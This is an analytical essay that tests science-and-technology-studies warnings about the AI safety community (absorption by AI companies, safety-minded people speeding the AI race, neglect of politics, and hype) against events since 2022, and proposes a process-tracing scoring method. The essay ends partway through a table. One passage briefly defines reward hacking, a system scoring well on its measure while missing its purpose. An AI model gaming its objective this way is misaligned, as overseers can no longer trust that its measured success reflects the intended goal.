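# Testing science-studies warnings about the AI safety community against events since 2022

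## Science studies, the AI safety community and the three warnings

Science and technology studies (STS) is the social study of how people make scientific knowledge, technology and expertise, and how these gain authority. The AI safety community is the network of researchers, funders, forums and organisations concerned with catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Many of its members came to the subject through effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to find out where money and effort do the most good, or through rationalism, a largely online movement for better reasoning. The community's money and public influence grew quickly from about 2022, when STS scholars began to study it, mostly as critics. Some warned about where its work would lead. Many people outside STS have also argued from institutions, incentives and power, so "STS-style" here describes any warning based on such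 arguments, whoever makes it.

The warnings can be summarized as three predictions. The first, absorption, was that safety experts would come to depend on AI companies for jobs, money, access to models or permission to speak, and that their work would end up serving the companies' aims. The second was that safety-minded people would speed up the race to build advanced AI that they feared. The third was that the community would treat AI risk as a technical matter for experts, leaving out power, interests, coalitions and public consent.

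### What STS studies

Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, in *What is STS?*, traces science studies to the years between the world wars and the early Cold War. The field's best-known early product is Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), which helped scholars see scientific facts as the outcome of investigations shaped by social conditions. Some scholars in the field now study science as an institution, asking what makes a fact credible or how a new discipline forms. Others study the effects and control of technology, asking questions such as who should take part in decisions about it or how a society should set safety standards. Jasanoff (2016), in *The Floating Ampersand*, calls these "two linked yet separate lines of inquiry". AI safety is an obvious subject for both, because it is a young discipline whose members also advise governments on safety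 standards.

An STS account of how a belief spread does not settle whether the belief is true. Scholars can show that fear of an AI catastrophe spreads through particular forums and grants, but the catastrophe may still be coming. The danger could also be real while the people who warn of it come to depend on the companies that create it.

Much of what follows relies on two ideas. The first, the "epistemic community", comes from the study of international relations. Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a journal issue on the subject applied the term to networks of experts who help governments work out their own interests when a problem is complex and the facts are uncertain. Members of such a network may come from different professions, but they share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for what counts as knowledge, and a policy project. One example is the American experts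 on nuclear arms control during the Cold War. According to Adler (1992), their government used their ideas as its basis for negotiating with the Soviet Union, which led to the limits on anti-ballistic missiles. Adler also found that this community consisted of several factions with some common ground and common rivals, and AI safety may likewise not be a single bloc.

"Boundary work" is the effort people put into deciding who counts as an expert. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, treated the old philosophical question of where science ends as a practical problem for scientists. Drawing the line brings them authority and careers, lets them deny both to "pseudoscientists", and protects their work from political interference. One of Gieryn's cases is the dispute in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh over phrenology, the reading of character from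 the shape of the skull. The two sides disagreed about whether phrenologists should have the standing of scientists, as well as about skulls.

### Who makes up the AI safety community

The community took shape mostly outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* begins its account with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago and whose writings drew many of today's researchers into the field. Transformer is an online publication about AI whose main funder is also the community's best-known funder, so this is close to an insider's account. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised a standard thought experiment about a machine that pursues paperclip-making to disastrous lengths. Technical work followed, and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) gives the central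 place in it to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda that turned the philosophers' worry into five engineering problems. One of the five is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its measure of success but misses the purpose behind it.

Most academics kept their distance from AI safety until recently. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that they had dismissed the field as "very fringe", and the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to what people feel towards a religious recruiter. This was also boundary work, in which academics excluded the safety researchers.

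The AI safety community has since set its own boundaries on who counts as an expert. Much of its discussion takes place on LessWrong, the main rationalist forum, and on a more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum ("alignment" is the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values). Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, compare the Alignment Forum to a journal, because its moderators judge who is expert enough to contribute. Applicants must first win the trust of existing members, and one way is to post a good deal of strong alignment work on LessWrong. A job in alignment is not enough. *From paperclips to bombs*, which classified LessWrong posts by the kind of risk they discuss, found a marked shift towards tangible risks after the release of ChatGPT. Most posters wrote about the whole range of risks, and the community did not split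 into camps.

AI safety funding comes from a small circle of donors. American federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so most organisations turn to donors, very often ones with ties to effective altruism. The most prominent is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which by Transformer's count has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI". Donors from the same circle also pay for much of the training. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its acceptance rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. 80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety* lists other ways into the field, such as fellowships, conferences, student groups and its own career advice. A student can go from a campus reading group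 to a fellowship to a salaried post without leaving this network.

Many AI safety researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other frontier companies, the firms that train the most capable models. Many also work at non-profits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which evaluates frontier models. Others work in universities or in safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. People move between these employers. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the American institute. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier companies.

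Close ties are normal in a small speciality, and Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled the resulting conflicts in good faith. But outsiders may rarely check the work. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine openly discussed their limitations. The study was a pilot with a single coder, and its statistical margin allows a true rate of outside checking as high as 28 per cent, which would still be low for a field concerned with catastrophic failure.

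The name "AI safety" itself marks a boundary between fields. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from the simplest definition, which includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that safety researchers and organisations do not consistently think or talk that way. Under that definition, people who study discrimination by algorithms would also be safety researchers, but most of them belong to a neighbouring field, AI ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* reports a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, which found that connections were mostly within each field and that the links between the two were fragile.

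### The study by Ahmed and colleagues

Later critics often start from *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an STS study of this network by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat and colleagues. It was published in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of the online journal First Monday. Ahmed explained the study's timing to Hendrix (2024) in a podcast discussion, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to a tight-knit community that Ahmed had known since graduate school, and Ahmed wanted to see how the money would affect it. The team asked what the study would be worth if the community had dissolved by 2023. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt and the FTX Future Fund closed, but the community kept growing.

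The researchers used qualitative methods to study how the community develops and maintains itself through its social, intellectual and organisational practices. They examined four "sites" where members do this work, aiming for a rich description that would serve as a first map of the landscape. Such a description can show the routes by which ideas and recruits travel, but not how far the same ideas would have travelled without those routes. Critics sometimes cite the study in support of claims that go beyond what it can show.

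The first of the four sites is online community-building, which includes career advice and forums that record the community's knowledge impressively fast. The second is forecasting. Alignment research makes most sense to people who expect far more capable AI within decades, so platforms such as Metaculus, where people post and score predictions, give researchers a reason to join the field, and a stronger one when progress is faster than forecast. The third site, research papers, matters most, according to Valenzuela and Harding's account of Ahmed's 2023 talk. Company staff and researchers at donor-funded non-profits write many of these papers, increasingly with academics. Alignment researchers do not, however, agree on how to measure progress. The last site is prize competitions, which offer large sums to attract people from the wider AI field. Ahmed considered them the least important of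 the four.

The team drew a claim about influence from this. Princeton CITP, the university centre where the team worked together, says in its summary of the research that members' dispersal through the technology industry, academia and policy organisations "ensures their continued input into global discourse about AI". "Ensures" is strong, but the collapse of FTX tested the idea fairly, and the community survived the loss of a very large donor. Figures are scarcest for the policy part of the claim. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the special issue, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits (longtermists give great moral weight to the far future) spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, but he did not say how he arrived at the sum.

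The claim is also in tension with the warning about absorption. Ahmed and colleagues describe the community influencing the companies and ministries where its members work, whereas in absorption the employer influences the employee. A safety researcher taking a job at OpenAI is equally consistent with both accounts, so counting such jobs cannot show which is right.

Some critics go much further than this study. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adopts the description of an epistemic community with shared methods and overlapping funders, and adds an argument from Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that the community's ideas descend from eugenics. The description does not depend on that argument. Ahmed even suggested at the Stanford workshop that researchers on fairness and accountability could learn from the safety community's skill at organising. Although Ahmed is a critic of the community and Transformer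 is a publication supported by its main donor, they largely agree about its forums, funders and employers.

### Why the warnings need a test

The two sides disagree about what events mean, including President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. At the Stanford workshop a few weeks later, the philosopher Seth Lazar said the order had adopted an existential-risk approach that might help heal the community's divisions. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, found that the order covered everything from civil rights and jobs to biological weapons, and concluded that "safety" had become a word loose enough for rival groups to share. The AI safety summit that Britain held days after the order also divides opinion. Anyone who had spent years trying to interest governments in catastrophic risk could count it a success, but Ahmed told Hendrix that nothing substantive happened there and called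 it a marketing ploy.

New models are even harder to interpret as evidence. When a company releases a stronger one, safety researchers can say that they were right about where the technology was heading, and critics can say that talk of all-powerful AI helped to drive the race. Torres made the critics' argument in the same podcast, claiming that Yudkowsky, the man best known for predicting doom, had helped to get DeepMind and OpenAI started. As long as each camp picks its events afterwards, neither can be shown to be wrong. A dated prediction, scored by rules set in advance, would make that possible.

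People inside the community have reason to want to know whether the warnings were right. Between March 2023 and February 2024, the interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked the community's own experts about its big mistakes, past or present. By 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* was suggesting that a technical community had sounded the alarm before it built a coalition with broad appeal, which is close to what the critics had said about politics.

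These are the main events to which both sides appeal:

- 11 November 2022: FTX files for bankruptcy.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- 1 November 2023: Britain opens the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
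- 17 November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within days.
- 29 September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from AI.
- 14 February 2025: Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.
- 3 June 2025: The US Commerce Department renames its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
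- March 2026: Campaigners hold the Stop the AI Race protest.

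## What was predicted, by whom and when

A text can count as a prediction only of events that came after it, which rules out much of what people now cite as foresight about AI safety. People worried about advanced AI helped found DeepMind in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and critics often give this as the clearest case of safety concern feeding the race. They may be right about the cause, but Torres made the point about DeepMind and OpenAI in a 2024 podcast, so it described events that had already happened. Of the older texts that bear on the warnings, only a 2007 article on nanotechnology by the philosopher Alfred Nordmann came before DeepMind.

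The rule also limits the use of more recent work. Ahmed and colleagues published their study in April 2024, so it cannot have predicted ChatGPT, the fall of FTX or the Bletchley summit. It can still be tested against later events, such as the veto of SB 1047 or the renaming of the safety institutes.

Many of the warnings are in the present tense because their authors thought the trouble had already begun. Such a warning predicts only that a pattern will last or spread. Many were also written about other subjects, such as gene editing or corporate ethics, and other people later applied them to AI safety. Anyone who does this has dozens of old controversies to choose from and will tend to pick one that resembles what has just happened. A borrowed warning therefore deserves less credit than one originally about AI safety, unless the mechanism it describes is also at work in the new case.

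### Absorption

The word "absorbed" comes from a study of a different group of employees. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) studied the people Silicon Valley companies had begun hiring to take charge of ethics after scandals such as Cambridge Analytica, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook users' data. It called them "ethics owners" because, in corporate language, to "own" a project is to be responsible for it across departments. The researchers interviewed 17 people, all from companies with more than 1,000 employees, and also used their own fieldwork and documents. Most interviewees had strong backgrounds in computer science. One wanted to start an ethics "race to the top" across the industry, a phrase Anthropic's leaders later used about safety.

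Metcalf and colleagues concluded that the commitment to ethics was "at risk of being absorbed within" three older commitments of the industry, which they called its logics:

- **Meritocracy** is the belief that success proves ability, and that the ability carries over to other fields. Engineers then seem the best people to judge the harms of their own products, and officials who miss a technical detail are easy to dismiss. At ethics workshops the researchers regularly heard self-regulation described as a way to hold off government regulation.
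- **Technological solutionism** treats a social problem as something an engineer can solve. Ethics becomes a checklist, a toolkit or a piece of software that measures bias, and when the team has run it, ethics "has been done".
- **Market fundamentalism** is the assumption that the market sets the limits of the possible. Ethics owners felt pressure to propose only what would not hurt revenue. One executive said that a company playing by rules that did not yet exist would be at a disadvantage.

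That executive was describing race dynamics in an interview about ethics staff, at least three years before ChatGPT. The first two warnings are therefore more closely related than they look, because safety staff will find it harder to make a company wait if its rivals will not, even if everyone is sincere.

The researchers argued, without accusing anyone of bad faith, that ethics owners adopt the company's methods because those methods win over engineers and managers, and so lose the ability to question the company's basic aims. Two problems then tend to follow. First, companies may come to treat mishaps as normal, as the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA had done before the Challenger disaster. Engineers and managers there followed sensible procedures for each moderate risk until one of those risks destroyed the shuttle. NASA had a clear idea of which losses were intolerable, but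 the technology companies had no such formal boundary. Second, companies publicise what they do about ethics but not which products they decided against launching, so they copy one another's visible gestures and share the same blind spots.

Seventeen interviews can show how such a mechanism works, but not how often it prevails. Metcalf and colleagues wrote that it was "too early to know" whether the new roles would make companies more ethical. Their interviewees said that technology companies usually took up ethics late, when they were large and confident of survival, and mostly to avoid risk. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, gave safety as a reason for existing. This could have protected safety staff, who did not have to persuade the company to take up safety. It could also have made absorption harder to notice, since the company's aims and the safety researchers' aims were supposed to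 be the same from the start.

Meredith Whittaker, then at New York University, put more weight on academics' material dependence on technology companies. In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) attributed the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade mainly to concentrated data and computing power, not to scientific breakthroughs. A handful of companies owned these resources, which academics needed for up-to-date research. This gave the companies influence over universities and over what the public could learn about AI. Whittaker's precedent was the Cold War, when, in Whittaker's account, the American military shaped what academics studied and punished those who dissented.

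Whittaker also wrote that companies were "working to co-opt and neutralize critique", partly by funding and promoting their weakest critics. These critics were often "AI ethics" institutions that discussed power as an abstract question of governance and took the industry's present form and the spread of AI for granted. Whittaker described another tactic, promoting technical remedies such as cash rewards for finding bias in a system, which brought good publicity and let elite engineers decide what counted as bias.

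Whittaker's essay went online on 10 November 2021, according to the publisher's record, after Anthropic was founded but before the main events considered here. It is mostly descriptive, but it can be read as predicting that researchers would depend more on company resources as AI research became more expensive, and that companies would favour critics who accepted their basic plans. A safety researcher who needs access to an unreleased model fits the first part at least as well as the academics Whittaker had in mind. The second part fits safety researchers less easily, because calling the favoured critics "weakest" is a judgement about whose criticism matters, and someone who says that a company's product might kill everyone is not obviously a weak critic.

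Neither of the two main texts on absorption is about AI safety. They make it reasonable to expect that safety experts would be absorbed, but neither contains that prediction.

### Races

The main early warning about an AI race came from people who worked on existential risk. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) observed that people were increasingly describing AI development as a race for strategic advantage, and not only in military settings. They thought the language reflected real changes, since industry research groups were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI. They distinguished the race narrative from the race itself and asked what harm each could do. They named two dangers, an incentive for "corner-cutting on safety and governance" and a higher risk of conflict. They also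 asked what the research community could do in response and whether a different way of talking about AI could encourage collaboration.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave dated *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* 15 November 2017. Ó hÉigeartaigh was then executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, and Cave headed the neighbouring Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The paper came out the following February at a conference on AI ethics, where it shared the best-paper award. The Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings together the leading AI companies, sponsored the award, according to CSER's *Best Paper Award*. The companies almost certainly knew of the argument. If they went on to race anyway, the pull of competition that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Cave described is a better explanation than ignorance.

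A similar warning soon reached foreign-policy readers. In April 2019 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, promoted a Foreign Affairs article about the "AI arms race". CNAS (2019) said the main danger, greater than that of falling behind, was that countries which believed they were in a race would all "rush to deploy unsafe AI systems". The same summary said there was no need to fear a robot uprising. The race warning therefore does not depend on whether the safety community's main fear is justified.

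Critics now put most emphasis on a narrower prediction, that the people who feared advanced AI would themselves speed it up. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's examples were companies and states, and the think tank was concerned about governments. Before 2022, the closest thing to this prediction was in a paper mainly about democracy by two junior researchers in the existential-risk field.

### The Asilomar precedent

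Critics who accuse the AI safety community of neglecting politics often begin with the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) retells the history. Scientists learned the technique in the early 1970s. The biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford then proposed to put DNA from a monkey virus into a virus that infects a common gut bacterium, and other scientists grew worried. In 1974 a committee under Berg published a letter asking for a pause in such research, the first voluntary moratorium in molecular biology. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, with a handful of lawyers and journalists, met for four days at the Asilomar conference centre in California to work out how to end the moratorium. They agreed on containment, meaning physical and biological barriers to keep altered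 organisms inside the laboratory. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into guidelines for the research it funded.

In 2015, biologists proposed to follow the example of Asilomar, which many scientists remember as a triumph of responsibility, in dealing with the gene-editing technique CRISPR. The STS scholars Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha objected in *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology. They argued that scientists at Asilomar had decided which forms of regulation society would get to consider. In their account, scientists first come forward to regulate themselves. The questions are then "narrowed to the risks that scientists know best", so everyone else has to defer to scientists about what is at stake. When members of the public raise wider questions, experts take this as a sign that the public has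 not understood the science. The three scholars said the public often understands well enough but has different ideas about how to live with the technology.

The organisers had explicitly left ethics and biosecurity off the agenda, and nobody came from the developing world. The scientists also did not address the deliberate release of modified organisms outside the laboratory, because they felt unable to assess it reliably. Release later became the central issue in the fight over genetically modified crops, which led to wrecked test plots, boycotts, import restrictions and a case at the World Trade Organization. Senator Edward Kennedy complained at the time that the scientists were making public policy, and "making it in private". Jasanoff and colleagues added that many American biologists saw self-regulation as a way to avoid legislation, and that it worked.

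There is good evidence that Asilomar left these subjects out, but it is much less clear that leaving them out caused the crop wars. Europeans and American farmers' competitors might have fought over modified crops whatever a meeting of biologists had discussed twenty years earlier. Berg thought the conference succeeded because its narrow agenda kept the experts to plausible risks that they could do something about. The meeting did improve laboratory safety. The organiser and the critics agree to a surprising extent about what happened there, but disagree about whether it was a good way to decide.

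In another article from 2015, Hurlbut objected to the model on democratic grounds. As Blue and Hogan summarise it, he held that a technology should be shaped by a shared and openly argued idea of the public good, not only by the people who stand to profit from it. Some of the original organisers had already come to accept part of this. When many of them met again in 2000 with ethicists, historians and officials, those present agreed that the old model no longer suited the times, because opinion had polarised and commercial interests had created conflicts of interest. In 2008 Berg, the man most associated with the model, gave a warning about absorption as good as any from its critics. He wrote that scientists from publicly funded institutions should settle the rules with the public early, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late".

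The AI safety community had studied the Asilomar precedent with some admiration. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a report on it as a case study in reducing risk. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, held an invitation-only conference on beneficial AI at the same site. The conference produced the 23 Asilomar AI principles, a voluntary code for research and development. The Future of Life Institute cited them in its March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause.

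Blue and Hogan, two Canadian scholars, argue that this process promoted longtermist beliefs, restricted public engagement and strengthened industry's control over the rules. They point out that well-known researchers on AI's present harms, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, neither attended the conference nor signed the principles or the letter. The paper is unreliable on the community's history. For instance, it credits the idea of effective altruism to Nick Bostrom, but the movement developed around other Oxford philosophers, chiefly William MacAskill and Toby Ord. However, its main argument rests on the guest list and the text of the principles, which are both on record.

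They also note where the two cases differ, and the differences weaken the borrowed warning. Asilomar's biologists kept to hazards they understood, while the 2017 conference spent much of its time on a danger that nobody understood well, so the narrowing that Jasanoff and colleagues described did not happen in that form. In 1974 the moratorium came first and gave experts time to meet, whereas the AI letter came six years after the principles. The biologists mostly had public funding, while wealthy individuals and technology companies had a large part in the AI meeting. The question of who sets the agenda still applies to both cases. Each time, a small group of invited experts chose the topics and wrote the rules, and the public heard about it afterwards.

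Under the date rule, Hurlbut and his colleagues, who published in 2015, get some credit for later events that followed the same pattern, but less because they were writing about genes. Blue and Hogan published in late 2024, when the principles were seven years old and the letter more than a year old. Their claim that the chances of an actual moratorium were "slim to none" can be tested only on later proposals to pause, because the six months that the letter asked for had run out in September 2023.

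### *Democratising Risk*

The most direct prediction about politics came from two researchers inside the field, Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded, and Luke Kemp of CSER. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2021) discusses the study of existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future prospects. Its main target was what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which combines the hope of a more-than-human future, the aim of creating as much well-being as possible, and the belief that the far future matters overwhelmingly. They admitted that this was an ideal type and that few writers held every part of it.

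Much of the paper is about moral philosophy, but its political argument doesn't depend on that part. Cremer and Kemp said that scholars of existential risk tend to treat dangerous technologies as if they arrived by themselves, like asteroids. If a technology is coming anyway, the only remaining question is whether a safe version comes first, and the analysis leaves out the people and interests that drive its development. They wrote that "attempts to change political or economic drivers of different risks get less attention", and noted that STS scholars mostly reject this kind of technological determinism.

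Cremer and Kemp's best example was AI. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord ranked AI as the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, and recommended research into building aligned general AI instead of delaying the technology, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. A report for British policymakers repeated the advice. Cremer and Kemp found this strange, because Ord had acknowledged that slowing down could help but still recommended supporting the development of the technology he considered most dangerous. They suggested surveys of citizens, moratoria and transparency measures as alternatives. They also noticed that researchers in the same field were often willing to stop dangerous work in biology. This may have been because bans seemed more practical there, or because advanced AI, unlike experiments on making viruses more dangerous, was part of the future these researchers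 wanted.

In December 2021, Cremer and Kemp came closest to predicting that safety-minded people would speed up the race. They warned that the approach risked "accepting or even speeding up disruptive technologies". They were thinking of policy advice and did not foresee safety researchers raising billions of dollars to train models. But their reasoning would also apply to that, because someone who believes that powerful AI is inevitable has a reason to want careful people to build it first.

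The approach Cremer and Kemp criticised has a serious defence, which they describe fairly. Its supporters favour "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Some argue that competition between states and companies will almost certainly produce any technology that gives a strong strategic advantage, so trying to ban one is wasted effort. Cremer and Kemp answered that nobody can reliably tell years ahead which inventions will be dangerous, and that it is hard to see why fine control over many linked technologies should be easier than a plain ban. Their historical example was a 1970s treaty against the military use of weather modification, after which research seems to have declined. It is a weak precedent because weather control never offered anything like the profits or military advantages that people expect from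 AI. Cremer and Kemp are right that governments have sometimes stopped technologies, but this does not show that governments could have stopped AI.

Two more of their predictions concerned who would make the decisions. The field was small and unrepresentative, with its main centres in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and it relied on a few very rich donors. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy alone had granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, not all of them existential. They thought it neither fair nor safe for a "homogenous group of experts" to try to influence powerful people directly. They expected ordinary citizens to be more cautious than their governments, and cited polling on nuclear weapons and climate change. If the same is true of AI, a community that neglected the public was overlooking a likely ally.

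They also feared securitisation, in which an issue moves from ordinary politics to military and intelligence officials. Nuclear weapons had given the American president sole power to order a launch and had brought far more official secrecy. They argued that fear of extinction from other causes could justify similar measures, even if the scholars who raised the alarm did not want them. Confirming this possibility would take a clear case of AI risk leading to emergency powers or secrecy.

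Cremer and Kemp dated the paper 28 December 2021, eleven months before ChatGPT. It is the critics' strongest claim to foresight among texts from before 2022, because it was about this community and named the mechanism. In a post called *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer wrote that the two had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over disagreements about the paper, including one about whether effective altruist donors would stop funding them and their institutions. They depended on donors rather than companies, but the worry about permission to speak was much the same. The post is one side of the story. Almost two dozen people reviewed drafts, and the authors thanked them for improving the paper, so the community was not simply closed to criticism.

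### Hype

A fourth warning, found in many of these texts, is about the attention that speculative dangers receive. Nordmann set it out in 2007 in *If and Then*, an article about the ethics of nanotechnology. Ethicists, he wrote, would begin by saying that if some technique one day allowed direct links between brains and computers, for example, we would face certain moral problems. A few pages later they had dropped the "if" and were urging readers to deal with the problems at once. Nordmann objected that they were treating a merely possible future as urgent without any evidence that it was coming. He argued that ethical attention is limited, and that time spent on incredible futures is not spent on the technologies people already have.

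Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, made a related complaint in a February 2021 online essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. Vinsel used the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a promoter's claims about a technology, such as that it will transform the world, but treats them as a reason for fear. Both sides benefit from the exaggeration, since it makes the company's product look powerful and the critic's work look urgent. Vinsel's targets included fellow academics, and STS scholars can produce criti-hype too.

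The two arguments imply that, in AI safety, talk of superhuman machines would advertise the companies' products and distract from present harms. Cremer and Kemp came close to saying this when they warned that a field looking for the one hazard that kills everybody "will end up writing science fiction". Gebru, Bender and two colleagues said it outright in March 2023, when they replied to the pause letter. According to Blue and Hogan, the four objected that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" oversold what automated systems could do and drew attention away from the companies responsible.

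These warnings combine the claim that fear of AI makes good advertising with the claim that the feared abilities are far off or imaginary. The first could be true even if the second is false, since a company could profit from frightening talk that turned out to be accurate. The second is unusually easy to test by seeing whether AI systems acquire those abilities. Nordmann's argument in particular depends on the predicted future not being credible, and loses its force once the "if" comes true.

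### The register

None of these authors gave a date or probability for a warning, and most wrote "may", "risk" or "threatens". The table groups their claims by the warning they support and gives the date from which each can count as a prediction. *Democratising Risk* appears twice because it contains separate claims about races and politics.

| Warning | Text and date | Field | Claim | About AI safety? | Mechanism |
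|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Metcalf and colleagues, summer 2019 | Social study of technology companies | Ethics is "at risk of being absorbed within" industry commitments | No, carried over from corporate ethics staff | Staff must work through engineering methods and protect revenue |
| Absorption | Whittaker, 10 November 2021 | Critical study of the AI industry | Companies are "working to co-opt and neutralize critique" | No, carried over from academic AI research and AI ethics | Companies control data, computing power and funding |
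| Races | Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, February 2018 | Existential risk and AI ethics | A race could reward "corner-cutting on safety and governance" | About AI development, by authors close to the community | Race talk and real competition both reward speed |
| Races | CNAS, 16 April 2019 | Security policy | "The perception of a race" will lead countries to deploy unsafe AI | About AI and states, not the community | Each country fears falling behind |
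| Races | Cremer and Kemp, 28 December 2021 | Existential risk | The field risks "accepting or even speeding up disruptive technologies" | Yes, as part of existential-risk studies | Experts think the technology inevitable and want a safe version first |
| Neglect of politics | Hurlbut, 2015 | STS | The Asilomar model gets democracy wrong | No, carried over from genetic engineering | Those who develop a technology also define the public good |
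| Neglect of politics | Jasanoff and colleagues, 2015 | STS | Questions are "narrowed to the risks that scientists know best" | No, carried over from genetic engineering | Experts set the agenda before the public can take part |
| Neglect of politics | Cremer and Kemp, 28 December 2021 | Existential risk | "Political or economic drivers" of risk get less attention | Yes, as part of existential-risk studies | Experts treat technology as an outside force and advise the powerful directly |
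| Neglect of politics | Blue and Hogan, late 2024 | Social study of science and media | The Asilomar AI process "restricts public engagement" | Yes, about the Future of Life Institute | Invited experts and wealthy backers write the principles |
| Hype | Nordmann, 2007 | Philosophy of technology | Speculative ethics treats a possible future as an urgent one | No, carried over from nanotechnology | The "if" in a conditional drops out of the argument |
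| Hype | Vinsel, February 2021 | History of technology and STS | "Criti-hype" feeds on the claims it criticises | No, carried over from technology criticism in general | Critics and promoters both gain from exaggeration |

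## How to score a warning against events

None of the eleven claims in the register can be tested as written. For example, Metcalf and colleagues describe corporate ethics as "at risk of being absorbed", which could be true even if the absorption never happens. To score a warning, someone has to restate it as a claim that could be false and decide what would count as evidence against it, preferably before checking what has happened since.

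The procedure has six steps:

1. Restate the warning so that some event could count against it. Say who will do what, and by when.
2. Write a weak version, in which the tendency appears, and a strong version, in which it dominates.
3. Name a rival explanation, another cause that would produce the same events without the warning being right.
4. List what one would expect to see if the warning is right and what one would expect if the rival is right.
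5. Look for events that are much likelier under one explanation than under the other. Set aside those that fit both equally well.
6. Give a verdict.

A warning can receive one of four verdicts. It is borne out if events fit its strong version clearly better than they fit the rival explanation. It is partly borne out if events support the weak version but not the strong one. It is not borne out if the tendency did not appear, or if the rival explanation fits events better. It cannot be scored if it is too vague to rule anything out, or if the evidence fits the warning and the rival explanation about equally well.

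The weak version of the absorption warning could be that some safety experts come to depend on AI companies and that this visibly changes some of their work. The strong version could be that, by the end of 2026, the companies' interests determine what most of these experts work on and say in public, at least when money or a product launch is at stake. A plausible rival explanation is that experts join companies because the models are there, keep their own judgement, and win some arguments and lose others, as senior staff do anywhere. Both explanations fit the fact that AI companies employ many safety researchers, so cases where safety and revenue conflict are a more useful test.

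How strongly an event supports a warning depends on the rival hypothesis it is tested against. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, give the example of a murder where the police find suspect A's glove at the scene. If the only other suspect is a stranger, the glove is strong evidence against A. If the other suspect is A's bitter ex-spouse, who could have taken the glove and planted it, the evidence is much weaker. "A is innocent" is too vague to serve as the rival hypothesis because it covers both cases, and "the safety experts were not absorbed" is too vague in the same way.

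Fairfield and Charman prefer rival explanations that exclude one another, but these are hard to construct when people have mixed motives. A researcher may join OpenAI for both the salary and access to its models. The *2019 Addendum* to David Collier's teaching article on process tracing credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with showing that rival explanations can also be coincident, congruent or inclusive. One solution is to place the possibilities on a scale from "mostly the company's interests" through "both about equally" to "mostly the expert's own judgement". The strong version of absorption is then the claim that the truth lies near "mostly the company's interests".

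### Four tests from process tracing

Process tracing is a method for working out what caused an event by examining evidence from within that one case. Political scientists use it when they cannot run an experiment or collect enough cases for statistics. Its four standard tests differ in how much a pass or a failure should change one's mind.

| Test | If the explanation passes | If it fails | Example for absorption |
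|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slight support | Slight doubt | A safety researcher leaves a non-profit for a frontier company |
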